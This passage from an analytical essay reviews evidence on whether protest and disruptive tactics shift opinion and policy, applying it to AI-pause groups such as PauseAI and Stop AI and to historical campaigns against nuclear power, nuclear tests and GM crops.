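All 14 of the newer movements were also on the left, and several joined long-running disputes, such as those over guns and immigration, on which many Americans had probably already made up their minds. Opinions about AI are newer, so a march might shift them more easily. The closest test of this is whether protests led unsure people to form a view. The share of people with an opinion rose by 0.7 points across the movements in the survey, and by close to zero for those planned in advance. That is discouraging for anyone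 who hopes marches will lead undecided people to take a position.

Some effects may be too slow for these methods to detect. Gethin and Pons cite a study by Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy of the first Earth Day, in 1970, which found that the event raised long-run support for protecting the environment, but only among people who had been of school age at the time. AI protesters can't count on an effect like this if they are right about the technology, because many of them expect superintelligence long before today's schoolchildren are old enough to hold positions of power.

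Social Change Lab, a British research group sympathetic to protest, is more optimistic. Its 2022 literature review concluded that protest movements can shift opinion and votes by a few percentage points, roughly what the Tea Party and civil rights studies report. It later surveyed around 120 academics who study social movements, and most thought protest tactics made a real difference to whether a movement succeeded. Their views deserve weight because they know the cases, but people who doubt that movements matter seldom spend a career studying them. A review also reflects any bias in which studies researchers chose to do. Gethin and Pons's study helps correct for this because its 14 movements weren't selected for having worked.

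### Laws and companies

Protesters usually want changes in opinions and votes to lead to something else, such as a law, and the Tea Party study has some direct evidence on this. The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 based on their votes on bills it cares about. Members whose districts had dry weather on the day of the rallies scored three to four points higher in 2010, which is about one additional conservative vote out of 24. For comparison, the average Republican scored 85 points higher than the average Democrat. Democrats from the dry districts were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire before the election, when fewer than 5% of all Democratic members retired.

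A change of one vote in 24 is meaningful for an afternoon of protest, but it may not have altered any law because, as Madestam and colleagues point out, many of the bills would have passed or failed anyway. The Tea Party also mostly wanted Congress to do less, so a member could satisfy it by voting no, whereas legislators would have to design and pay for an AI treaty with inspectors.

Protest can also produce laws that the protesters oppose. Wasow counted mentions of riots by members of Congress in the 1960s and found that they usually rose just after violent protests did. In April 1968 an anti-riot measure that conservatives wanted became part of that year's Civil Rights Act. But officials don't always follow the voters. Wasow cites Richard Fording's finding that, under certain conditions, violent protest by Black Americans led to more spending on welfare for families, while such protest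 was driving white voters away from the Democrats.

None of these studies measured a company's decisions. Votes, survey answers and congressional scores affect an AI developer only if a government then regulates it. Gethin and Pons mention research on share prices during Egypt's Arab Spring. A falling share price gives managers reason to worry, but in Luders's terms it is a disruption cost, and it doesn't show that any company conceded anything. The demand for a conditional pause is addressed to chief executives, so the best studies of protest provide very little evidence about whether it would succeed. The history of campaigns against particular technologies is more relevant, although researchers can't use variation in the weather to isolate the effect of those campaigns.

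### The 3.5 percent rule

Campaigners who want a turnout target often quote the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a record of campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. According to figures Wasow quotes from their 2008 article, nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%.

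Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign against it. The figure counts people who were active at the campaign's peak, not those who only signed a petition or expressed support in a poll. In the United States today, 3.5% would be about 12 million people.

In 2020 Chenoweth reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, where governments survived movements larger than 3.5% of the population. She called the figure a rule of thumb about the past and warned against treating it as a law. Many campaigns won with far fewer people. Very few reached 3.5%, so the claim that movements that large nearly always win is based on few cases.

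Cause and effect are also hardest to separate here. By the time one person in thirty is willing to risk arrest or worse, the government has probably lost the support of most of the country, and perhaps of part of its army. The crowd may be as much a sign of the regime's collapse as a cause of it. An organiser who brought 3.5% of a contented population to the capital would have no reason to expect the same result.

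Even if the rule were reliable, it would be weak evidence about regulating a technology. A dictator falls when police and soldiers stop obeying him, but AI companies don't depend on them in this way. Protesters also need to remove a dictator only once, while a pause would have to hold for years in several countries. It is clear when a campaign against a dictator has succeeded, but technology policy often produces partial measures, such as a reporting rule or a six-month delay, that one researcher might count as a success and another as a failure. And in a democracy, people who like using chatbots can easily outvote 3.5% of the public.

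### Do protests work less often than they used to?

Gethin and Pons cite later work by Chenoweth reporting that nonviolent campaigns have reached their lowest success rate in more than a century. In a 2026 opinion essay for Persuasion, Maria Kuznetsova and Dan Storyev write that about 65% of nonviolent movements to overthrow a dictator succeeded in the 1990s, compared with 34% in the late 2010s. Kuznetsova and Storyev, who both grew up in Putin's Russia, blame governments that have learned to prevent protests and to help one another suppress them.

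The decline seems to be real, but a falling success rate doesn't prove that protest has become less effective in any given place. Suppose that in one decade ten campaigns challenge weak governments and seven win. In the next decade, seven of ten similar campaigns win, but social media has made it easy to start a movement, so another twenty campaigns challenge strong governments and four of those win. The overall success rate falls from 70% to 37%, although no campaign had a worse chance than before.

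Kuznetsova and Storyev themselves make a version of this point in their essay. They argue that the peaceful revolutions of the early 2000s succeeded where governments were already weak, and note that Georgia's president couldn't pay his police. If the weak governments fell first, later protesters faced stronger opponents.

Violent movements have done even worse. Persuasion puts their current success rate at around 8%, down from a peak of more than 40% in the 1970s. Nonviolent campaigns used to succeed about twice as often as violent ones and now seem to succeed about four times as often, so the decline in their success rate is not a reason to give up on nonviolence.

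Kuznetsova and Storyev extend their argument to the United States, where conditions are closer to those AI protesters face. They say the No Kings rallies of March 2026, which brought out millions of people at more than 3,000 locations against the Trump administration, achieved almost nothing. They contrast these rallies with Minneapolis, where residents followed immigration agents around the city, skipped work and organised boycotts until officials retreated. The contrast fits what Gethin and Pons found about large marches that people soon forget. But Kuznetsova and Storyev chose the two cases knowing how both had turned out, and officials may have had other reasons to leave Minneapolis.

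## Does disruptive protest help or harm a cause?

Disruptive protesters block a road, chain a door or occupy a lobby so that others can't carry on as normal. The Minneapolis residents who followed immigration agents around were similarly trying to make the agents' work harder. Disruption tends to attract more attention than a polite march, but many people who share the protesters' aims fear that it turns the public against the cause.

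### The activist's dilemma

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested this fear in six experiments. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants read about a moderate protest and others read about an extreme one, defined as a protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Blocking a highway counts as extreme under this definition, even if nobody gets hurt.

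The extreme protesters won less support in all six experiments. An early draft of the paper gives figures for one of them, about a fictional animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Average support for the group was 3.07 when its members marched peacefully and 2.60 when they did something illegal, such as breaking into an animal testing facility. Support was no lower, at 2.62, when their behaviour was even more extreme.

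In five of the six experiments, people who disliked the tactics also became less supportive of the cause. Sympathisers reacted much as everyone else did. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, conservatives thought less of anti-abortion protesters who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals thought less of protesters who caused a traffic jam to keep Donald Trump's supporters from a campaign event. Feinberg said that extreme anti-Trump protests even made participants more willing to support Trump (Dolan, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, 2020).

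The researchers' explanation is that people see such tactics as immoral, feel less sympathy for the protesters and stop identifying with them. Activists face a dilemma because the same tactics can win publicity and put pressure on institutions. They may also underestimate how much public support the tactics lose. In the researchers' pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and the activists generally expected these tactics to increase public support.

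Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, whereas outside the laboratory a radical act usually reaches far more people than a moderate one. Put simply:

change in supporters = people who hear about the protest × average change per person

Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, gaining 2,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 3 million people does better even if it wins over only 0.1% of them, or 3,000. But if it drives away 0.1% instead, the movement loses 3,000 supporters. Ozden's objection therefore holds only if disruption gains more supporters than it loses.

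Testing whether disruptive protest helps or harms a cause requires a comparison with no protest, because extreme and moderate protests might both be better or worse than none. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint about an experiment on 8,001 French people, includes such a control group. Participants saw a peaceful march, an occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the action, the larger the reductions. If these results hold outside the survey, extreme protests harm a cause more when more people see them.

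Not every study finds that disruptive protest damages the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Nylund and his colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain about climate protests. Blockading and spray-painting property could turn people against the activists who did it, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered support for the wider movement or for climate action. Their samples were much smaller than the French one, so they could have missed a modest drop in support.

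### When radicals help moderates

Even an unpopular group might help its allies. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderate groups that its more extreme groups cause. It could be positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, or negative if people blame the whole movement for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this question. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups in turn. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and that some of its members advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which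 held peaceful demonstrations.

Average support for the peaceful second animal rights group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale if the first group was radical, and 5.01 if it wasn't. The radical tactics lowered support for the first group by 0.95 points, about four times what the second group gained. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, concerned climate change. Its radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, which raised support for the moderates from about 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The moderates' gains in both experiments were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

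Simpson and colleagues varied the first group's demands separately from its tactics. Demanding an end to all human use of animals lowered the group's rating by nearly two points, more than its tactics did, but had little effect on how people saw the moderates. This evidence suggests that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little to make PauseAI look moderate, but that blocking doors might.

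Neither experiment found any change in support for the movement's broader aims. The design may also have favoured a positive effect, since people read about the two groups one after the other, with the contrast fresh in their minds. Results from other experiments are less consistent. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about two campaigns. Radicals increased support for the moderates in a British campaign over university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking the main result was lower support for the radicals. The large French experiment found no benefit to a moderate group.

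### The motorway survey

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022 by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew of the plan in advance, so it arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the blockade. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again afterwards. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Its co-authors include Ozden and the same Simpson who ran the 2022 experiments.

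Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Social Change Lab says this is equivalent to 1.75 million people, but a United Nations climate summit opened during the same fortnight and may have caused much of the rise. The stronger evidence comes from comparing individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth:

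predicted change in support for Friends of the Earth = 0.09 × change in awareness of Just Stop Oil

Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If the 0.09 is in the survey's own points, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.02, but the actual rise was 0.06. Even if the whole association was causal, the blockade would then explain only about a third of the actual rise.

The summit still complicates this comparison, because people who follow climate news closely would have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit explained the result, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policy, and it didn't. That makes the summit a less likely explanation, but the news that fortnight could have improved Friends of the Earth's image without changing anyone's mind about policy.

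Support for climate policy rose overall, but its link with awareness of Just Stop Oil was, if anything, slightly negative, and small enough to be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation. As people heard more about the blockade, those who already disliked Friends of the Earth seemed to become less favourable to climate policy, while those who admired the group seemed to become more favourable.

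The research looks less contradictory once the three outcomes are separate:

| Research | Disruptive protesters | Moderate groups | Cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support | Not tested | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | More support | No detectable change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Not tested | More support as awareness grew | No clear link |
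| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Less support | No detectable change | Less support |

A person might despise protesters who chain doors, think better of PauseAI by comparison, and still oppose a treaty that would stop new AI models. Disliking Stop AI doesn't directly make a pause less likely, since nobody has to vote for Stop AI. More support for PauseAI could bring it donations and meetings with legislators. But a pause needs people to support the policy itself, and none of these four studies found that disruption increased support for a policy.

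### Blocking the doors

Guido Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience before he turned to AI. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, Fortune reported. He met Sam Kirchner, with whom he co-founded Stop AI, through PauseAI, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune, "I kicked them out." Her organisation makes volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. It said the two men had wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstruct people leaving, according to a statement copied in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

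On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Police arrested three people, including Reichstadter. The case itself drew some publicity that autumn, when someone from the public defender's office climbed on stage at an event with Sam Altman and served him a subpoena to appear at the trial, as Transformer reported.

Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, stood trial in 2026 over a protest that blocked access to OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). The jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI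 headquarters*, 2026). San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said in her office's announcement that the verdict rejected the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end.

Stop AI held another disruptive protest on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. After a separate, lawful rally that morning, its members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance. San Francisco police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Reichstadter told the crowd this was "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action".

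How well the climate research applies to these blockades depends partly on whom they inconvenience. Blocking an AI company's office delays its employees but not commuters. When Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no harm to support for climate policy in its polling, and suspected that the choice of target was one reason. Stop AI may therefore lose less sympathy than protesters who block a motorway. But it could still lose sympathisers, since the conservatives in Feinberg's experiment disliked the clinic blockade despite generally opposing abortion.

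The case for a helpful radical flank is weaker for AI than for climate, because the public has to know both the radical group and the moderate one and be able to tell them apart. Before the motorway blockade, 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for decades. PauseAI dates from 2023, and its name is easily confused with Stop AI's. Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements with a clear division between radicals and moderates.

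Willer and his colleagues suggest that a new movement might start with extreme tactics to get noticed and become more moderate later. That advice seems to suit AI protesters, who are still little known. But the researchers also think that extreme protests are unlikely to change opinion on long-debated causes, such as abortion. The public has argued about superintelligence for only a few years, so a blockade could have a larger effect on opinion of the cause, for better or worse.

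### Refusing to eat

The experiments on extreme tactics provide little evidence about hunger strikes, because a hunger striker harms nobody else and needn't get in anyone's way. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the risk to human existence and call for an end to AI development. Amodei didn't respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". His strike inspired Michaël Trazzi to begin one outside Google DeepMind.

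Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 and said he could go without food for 40 days or more. He reasoned that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go on that long, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast.

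Callender said he would stop if any one of eight things happened, and TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes them. Anthropic could bring about only two of them on its own:

- putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products
- halting all AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty

Governments could end the strike by ratifying a treaty or by using executive powers to halt RSI in the United States. The other four conditions allowed Callender to stop without a concession, for example if his health declined past limits he had set or if he decided his time would be better spent elsewhere.

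Callender's demand for a warning is clever because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. Telling customers too would be a much smaller concession than a pause. The health limit on the strike is sensible, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to wait, since the strike will end soon whatever the company does. The officials Lipsky described also waited out volunteers who couldn't keep up their protests.

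### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner, a senior member of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", according to Fortune. Stop AI alleged that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. The reports don't describe an attack on OpenAI's staff.

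The attempted firebombing of Altman's home on 10 April 2026 went further. Police arrested a suspect, who allegedly also tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building. These accusations date from the first days of the case, before any trial. Neither episode was civil disobedience, which excludes violence. Kaufmyn was convicted of blocking a business, and that conviction shouldn't count as evidence that AI protesters are violent.

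The public may not distinguish moderate activists from radical ones. Online commentators called the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Simpson and colleagues warned that opponents could weaken or even reverse the radical flank effect by persuading people that moderates and radicals belong to the same group. PauseAI is especially exposed to this because, as Transformer reported, it organised a protest in 2024 with the man whom Stop AI later accused of making threats.

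Wasow estimates that violent protests in the 1960s lost votes for the protesters' side, so AI safety groups have a practical as well as a moral reason to distance themselves from violence. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement, but quickly parted ways with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

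## When has protest stopped or slowed a technology?

Protesters have fought many technologies, a few of which stopped or slowed down. The best-known cases are nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetically modified (GM) crops. Protesters got part of what they wanted in all three, but other factors also helped each time, such as rising costs, a crisis that frightened both superpowers or a food scare.

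### Nuclear power: similar protests, different results

By the mid-1970s, people in most rich democracies were protesting against nuclear power. They wanted no new reactors, and many also wanted existing ones closed. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) compared the share of electricity that eight countries planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988.

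| Country | Planned in 1974 | Reached by 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50% | 66% |
| France | 68% | 70% |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% |
| Britain | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% |

In the late 1970s, France's anti-nuclear movement mobilised more people than any other in Europe. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people demonstrated against an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville in July 1977, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. The demonstration ended in a violent clash with police, the movement never fully recovered, and the government carried on building.

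Herbert Kitschelt gave the best-known explanation in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He compared four countries on how easily outsiders could get their demands considered and how well the government could carry out the policies it chose.

| | Government can carry out its policy | Government struggles to |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to outside demands** | Sweden | United States |
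| **Closed to them** | France | West Germany |

Opponents of nuclear power mostly lobbied, sued and campaigned in elections in the open systems, and were more likely to occupy sites and fight the police in the closed ones. Their gains depended on how well the government could carry out its policies. Sweden's parties took up the issue, and the government could act on a new policy. The American and West German governments went on supporting nuclear power but couldn't push it past courts, regulators and local authorities, so opponents won long delays. French officials could ignore the protesters and build the reactors anyway.

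Delmas and Heiman (2001) reach a similar view of the two extremes, France and the United States, in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*. They argue that divided power, independent courts and organised opponents kept the American government from making a promise the nuclear industry could trust. Such a promise matters because reactors take many years to earn back their cost.

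In early 1975 a few hundred protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in West Germany. Police removed them, but within days several thousand people reoccupied the site and stayed for most of the year. Opponents also sued. Officials had ordered work to begin at once, saying the region would otherwise run short of electricity. In March a court in Freiburg withdrew the order because it didn't believe them. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four other plants.

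Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* found that opponents of nuclear power brought a considerable number of cases in France, as well as in West Germany and the United States. But French judges could consider little beyond whether officials had followed the licensing procedure. Between 1975 and 1981, French opponents challenged more than fourteen planned plants and almost always lost.

Kitschelt's comparison can't really test his theory because it has only one country in each category, and which category each country belongs in is debatable. Kolb, for example, counts West Germany among the most open countries because he treats strong courts and a federal system as ways for protesters to influence policy.

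Kolb, who worked for a German foundation that funds protest movements, tried to do better with 18 countries. For the years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, he calculated:

share of programme prevented = reactors planned or started but abandoned ÷ all reactors intended

The best predictor of this share was how badly the political parties had split over nuclear power, followed by public opinion. The strength of a country's movement didn't predict it. Movements also did better in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where nobody had yet built a nuclear power station and governments therefore had less to lose by conceding. Open institutions mattered only among the other 14 countries. The chapter *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly argues that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy.

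Austria shows how much a split among politicians could matter. It had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf by 1978, and the governing Social Democrats called a referendum on opening it, expecting to win. Most leaders of the conservative opposition urged people to vote no, although their party had no official position. The reactor's opponents won with 50.47% of the vote.

These correlations don't show what caused what. Parties may have split because protesters had made nuclear power unpopular, or they may have split for other reasons and given protesters an opening. Public opinion, too, may have been a cause or an effect of protesters' success. In France, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by two percentage points in 1978, but supporters led by three points in 1987. In Italy, supporters led by 24 points in 1978 and opponents by 46 in 1987. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people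 turned against nuclear power where protesters were already winning, and accepted it where it looked inevitable. This is plausible for France, but Chernobyl came between the two surveys and probably accounts for some of the change in Italy.

### Was it the protests, the costs or the accidents?

Many reactors were never finished because electricity companies stopped wanting them. Building costs soared, and after the oil crisis of 1973 demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. On this view, the nuclear industry was already in trouble when people protested against it.

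Kolb replies that the protesters caused some of the trouble. Lawsuits held up construction, officials took longer over each permit so that it would survive in court, and safety rules became stricter. He cites a 1981 study which calculated that West German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 without the delays from court orders and new safety requirements:

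share of cost due to delay = (14.7 − 6.1) ÷ 14.7 ≈ 59%

The protesters' share must be smaller than that, since engineers learn from running reactors and regulators would have tightened some rules anyway. But the delays from lawsuits also helped the protesters by giving a plant's owners time to discover that they didn't need it. Otherwise, they might have finished building it first.

Protest doesn't explain every planned reactor that never opened. Britain fell further short of its 1974 plan than West Germany did, even though the British anti-nuclear movement was very weak, and Koopmans and Duyvendak blame most of the delays on problems within the industry. Kolb's measure can therefore overstate the effect of protest, because it counts planned reactors that never opened, whatever the reason.

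The effects of accidents are harder to separate from those of protest, because an accident both alarms governments and brings people onto the streets. Chernobyl offers a rough test, since fallout reached many countries at about the same time. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported by one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, rose more modestly in Switzerland and only slightly in France, and didn't change in the Netherlands. West Germans already had a campaign to join, and less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria.

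After an accident, the Dutch government, which was about to face an election, quickly postponed its decision on new nuclear power stations. Only a few dozen people turned up to the rallies that followed. An accident could therefore halt a project with hardly any protest, although earlier campaigners had probably helped to persuade Dutch voters.

Some victories lasted much longer than others. Zwentendorf never opened. Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new plants in 1990. After a 1980 referendum, Sweden's parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010, but that year it voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones.

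Germany's anti-nuclear protesters had to win more than once. The Green party, which grew out of their movement, joined a coalition in 1998 that agreed to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, according to Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023). After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, there were huge protests, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed course. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis. Fukushima set off the reversal, but few other governments reacted to it so strongly, and the Greens' decades of campaigning are a likely reason Merkel's did.

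### The ban on nuclear tests

Governments wanted nuclear weapons largely because their rivals had them, which makes these weapons a closer match to AI than power stations are.

The movement against nuclear tests grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had predicted. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Campaigners demanded an end to all tests. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists. Parents worried especially about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that researchers were finding in milk and children's teeth.

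The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their nuclear tests in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

In *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives campaigners much of the credit for nuclear restraint, arguing that public pressure repeatedly pushed reluctant governments into it. Some activists also served as go-betweens. Norman Cousins, a founder of the American campaign group SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and later helped build Senate support for the 1963 test ban treaty.

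Sceptics credit Kennedy and Khrushchev for the 1963 test ban. Both were frightened by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, had recently completed large series of tests, and wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. Khrushchev had also broken the earlier suspension of testing despite the protests, and he didn't have to win an election.

The terms of the treaty suggest that both sides are partly right. Governments dealt with fallout, the harm the public could see, but continued the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, all the later ones underground. Inspection was one obstacle to a complete ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many site visits to allow. As Aaron Scher conceded, inspectors enforcing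 an AI treaty would have similar trouble.

The ban on atmospheric tests has held among the countries that signed it in 1963. France and China didn't sign, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Protesters also had some success inside the Soviet Union, once Mikhail Gorbachev had made protest much safer. A movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov began in Kazakhstan in 1989. Harrison says it forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned nuclear tests, and the test site closed two years later.

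### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal, known as the Freeze, asked each side to stop only if the other did, like a conditional pause in AI. On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people marched through New York to support disarmament. Campaigners collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states.

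The freeze never happened, although the House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution in May 1983. The resolution had no legal force, the Senate never agreed to it, and the House approved money for a new long-range missile later that month. In 1984 American voters re-elected Ronald Reagan by a landslide over Walter Mondale, who supported the Freeze.

Reagan did change his tone, however. He had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told the protesters, "I'm with you." Harrison also quotes him telling his secretary of state in 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty to scrap medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they signed one to reduce long-range weapons.

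Wittner again sees a hostile government giving way to public pressure. He adds that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), gives the movement a smaller role. He argues that the Freeze grew so fast partly because Reagan's military build-up and his officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war alarmed the public and shut moderate arms-control experts out of government. Politicians then adopted the Freeze in a weaker form, and it faded as arms control returned to normal politics.

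The sceptics have a stronger case here than with the test ban. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons long before the march, and the first treaty came only after the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to cut military spending. Supporters of NATO's policy also argue that Moscow agreed to scrap its medium-range missiles because the West had ignored the protesters and deployed its own in 1983.

The timing also weakens the case for the Freeze, which peaked about four years before the first treaty. The movement's most likely effect was on Reagan, who by 1985 had publicly committed himself to talks and could respond when Gorbachev offered concessions. The 1987 treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

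### Genetically modified crops

Most Europeans paid little attention to GM crops before 1996. In March that year, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. GM crops began arriving in Europe at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither mad cow disease nor the cloning involved GM crops, but newspapers began writing about the crops more often and with more hostility.

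Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain, according to Harrison's longer study, *Go Mobilize*. He spent 70 to 80 hours researching the history for the study and surveyed six historians.

Campaigners wanted genetically modified crops out of Europe's fields and shops. Harrison found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups blocked ships, dressed as superheroes to occupy the offices of the seed company Monsanto, and pulled up experimental crops, often in secret. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

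Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets with leaflets and publicity. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed by spring 1999. This was fairly easy for them because shoppers got very little from GM ingredients and conventional ones were still available.

From 1997, several countries were already banning genetically modified crops that the European Union (EU) had approved, and some of them had Green parties in government. In June 1999 five countries refused to accept any new approvals. No formal law halted approvals, but the EU gave none between October 1998 and May 2004. By then, the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization.

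The effect on European farming has lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But the protesters' victory is smaller than it looks from those figures, because European farmers import a lot of GM soya to feed their animals.

The main rival explanation is mad cow disease, which destroyed trust in food regulators just as the crops arrived. Until then, campaigners had been criticising genetic engineering since the 1980s without much success. But the scare about beef didn't have to spread to soya, and the campaigners worked hard to make sure that it did. Harrison also looked for an alliance between environmentalists and companies that wanted protection from American competitors, which could have been another explanation, but didn't find one.

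Americans ate the same crops with little objection. The power to block approval explains this better than a more relaxed attitude to risk. In Europe a handful of national governments could stall everyone else, whereas American regulation was centralised in federal agencies and no state had a comparable veto. Harrison notes that the United States regulated many hazards more cautiously than Europe did from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. The United States also hadn't had a food scandal like Britain's, and its farmers were taking up the new seeds quickly.

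### The supersonic airliner

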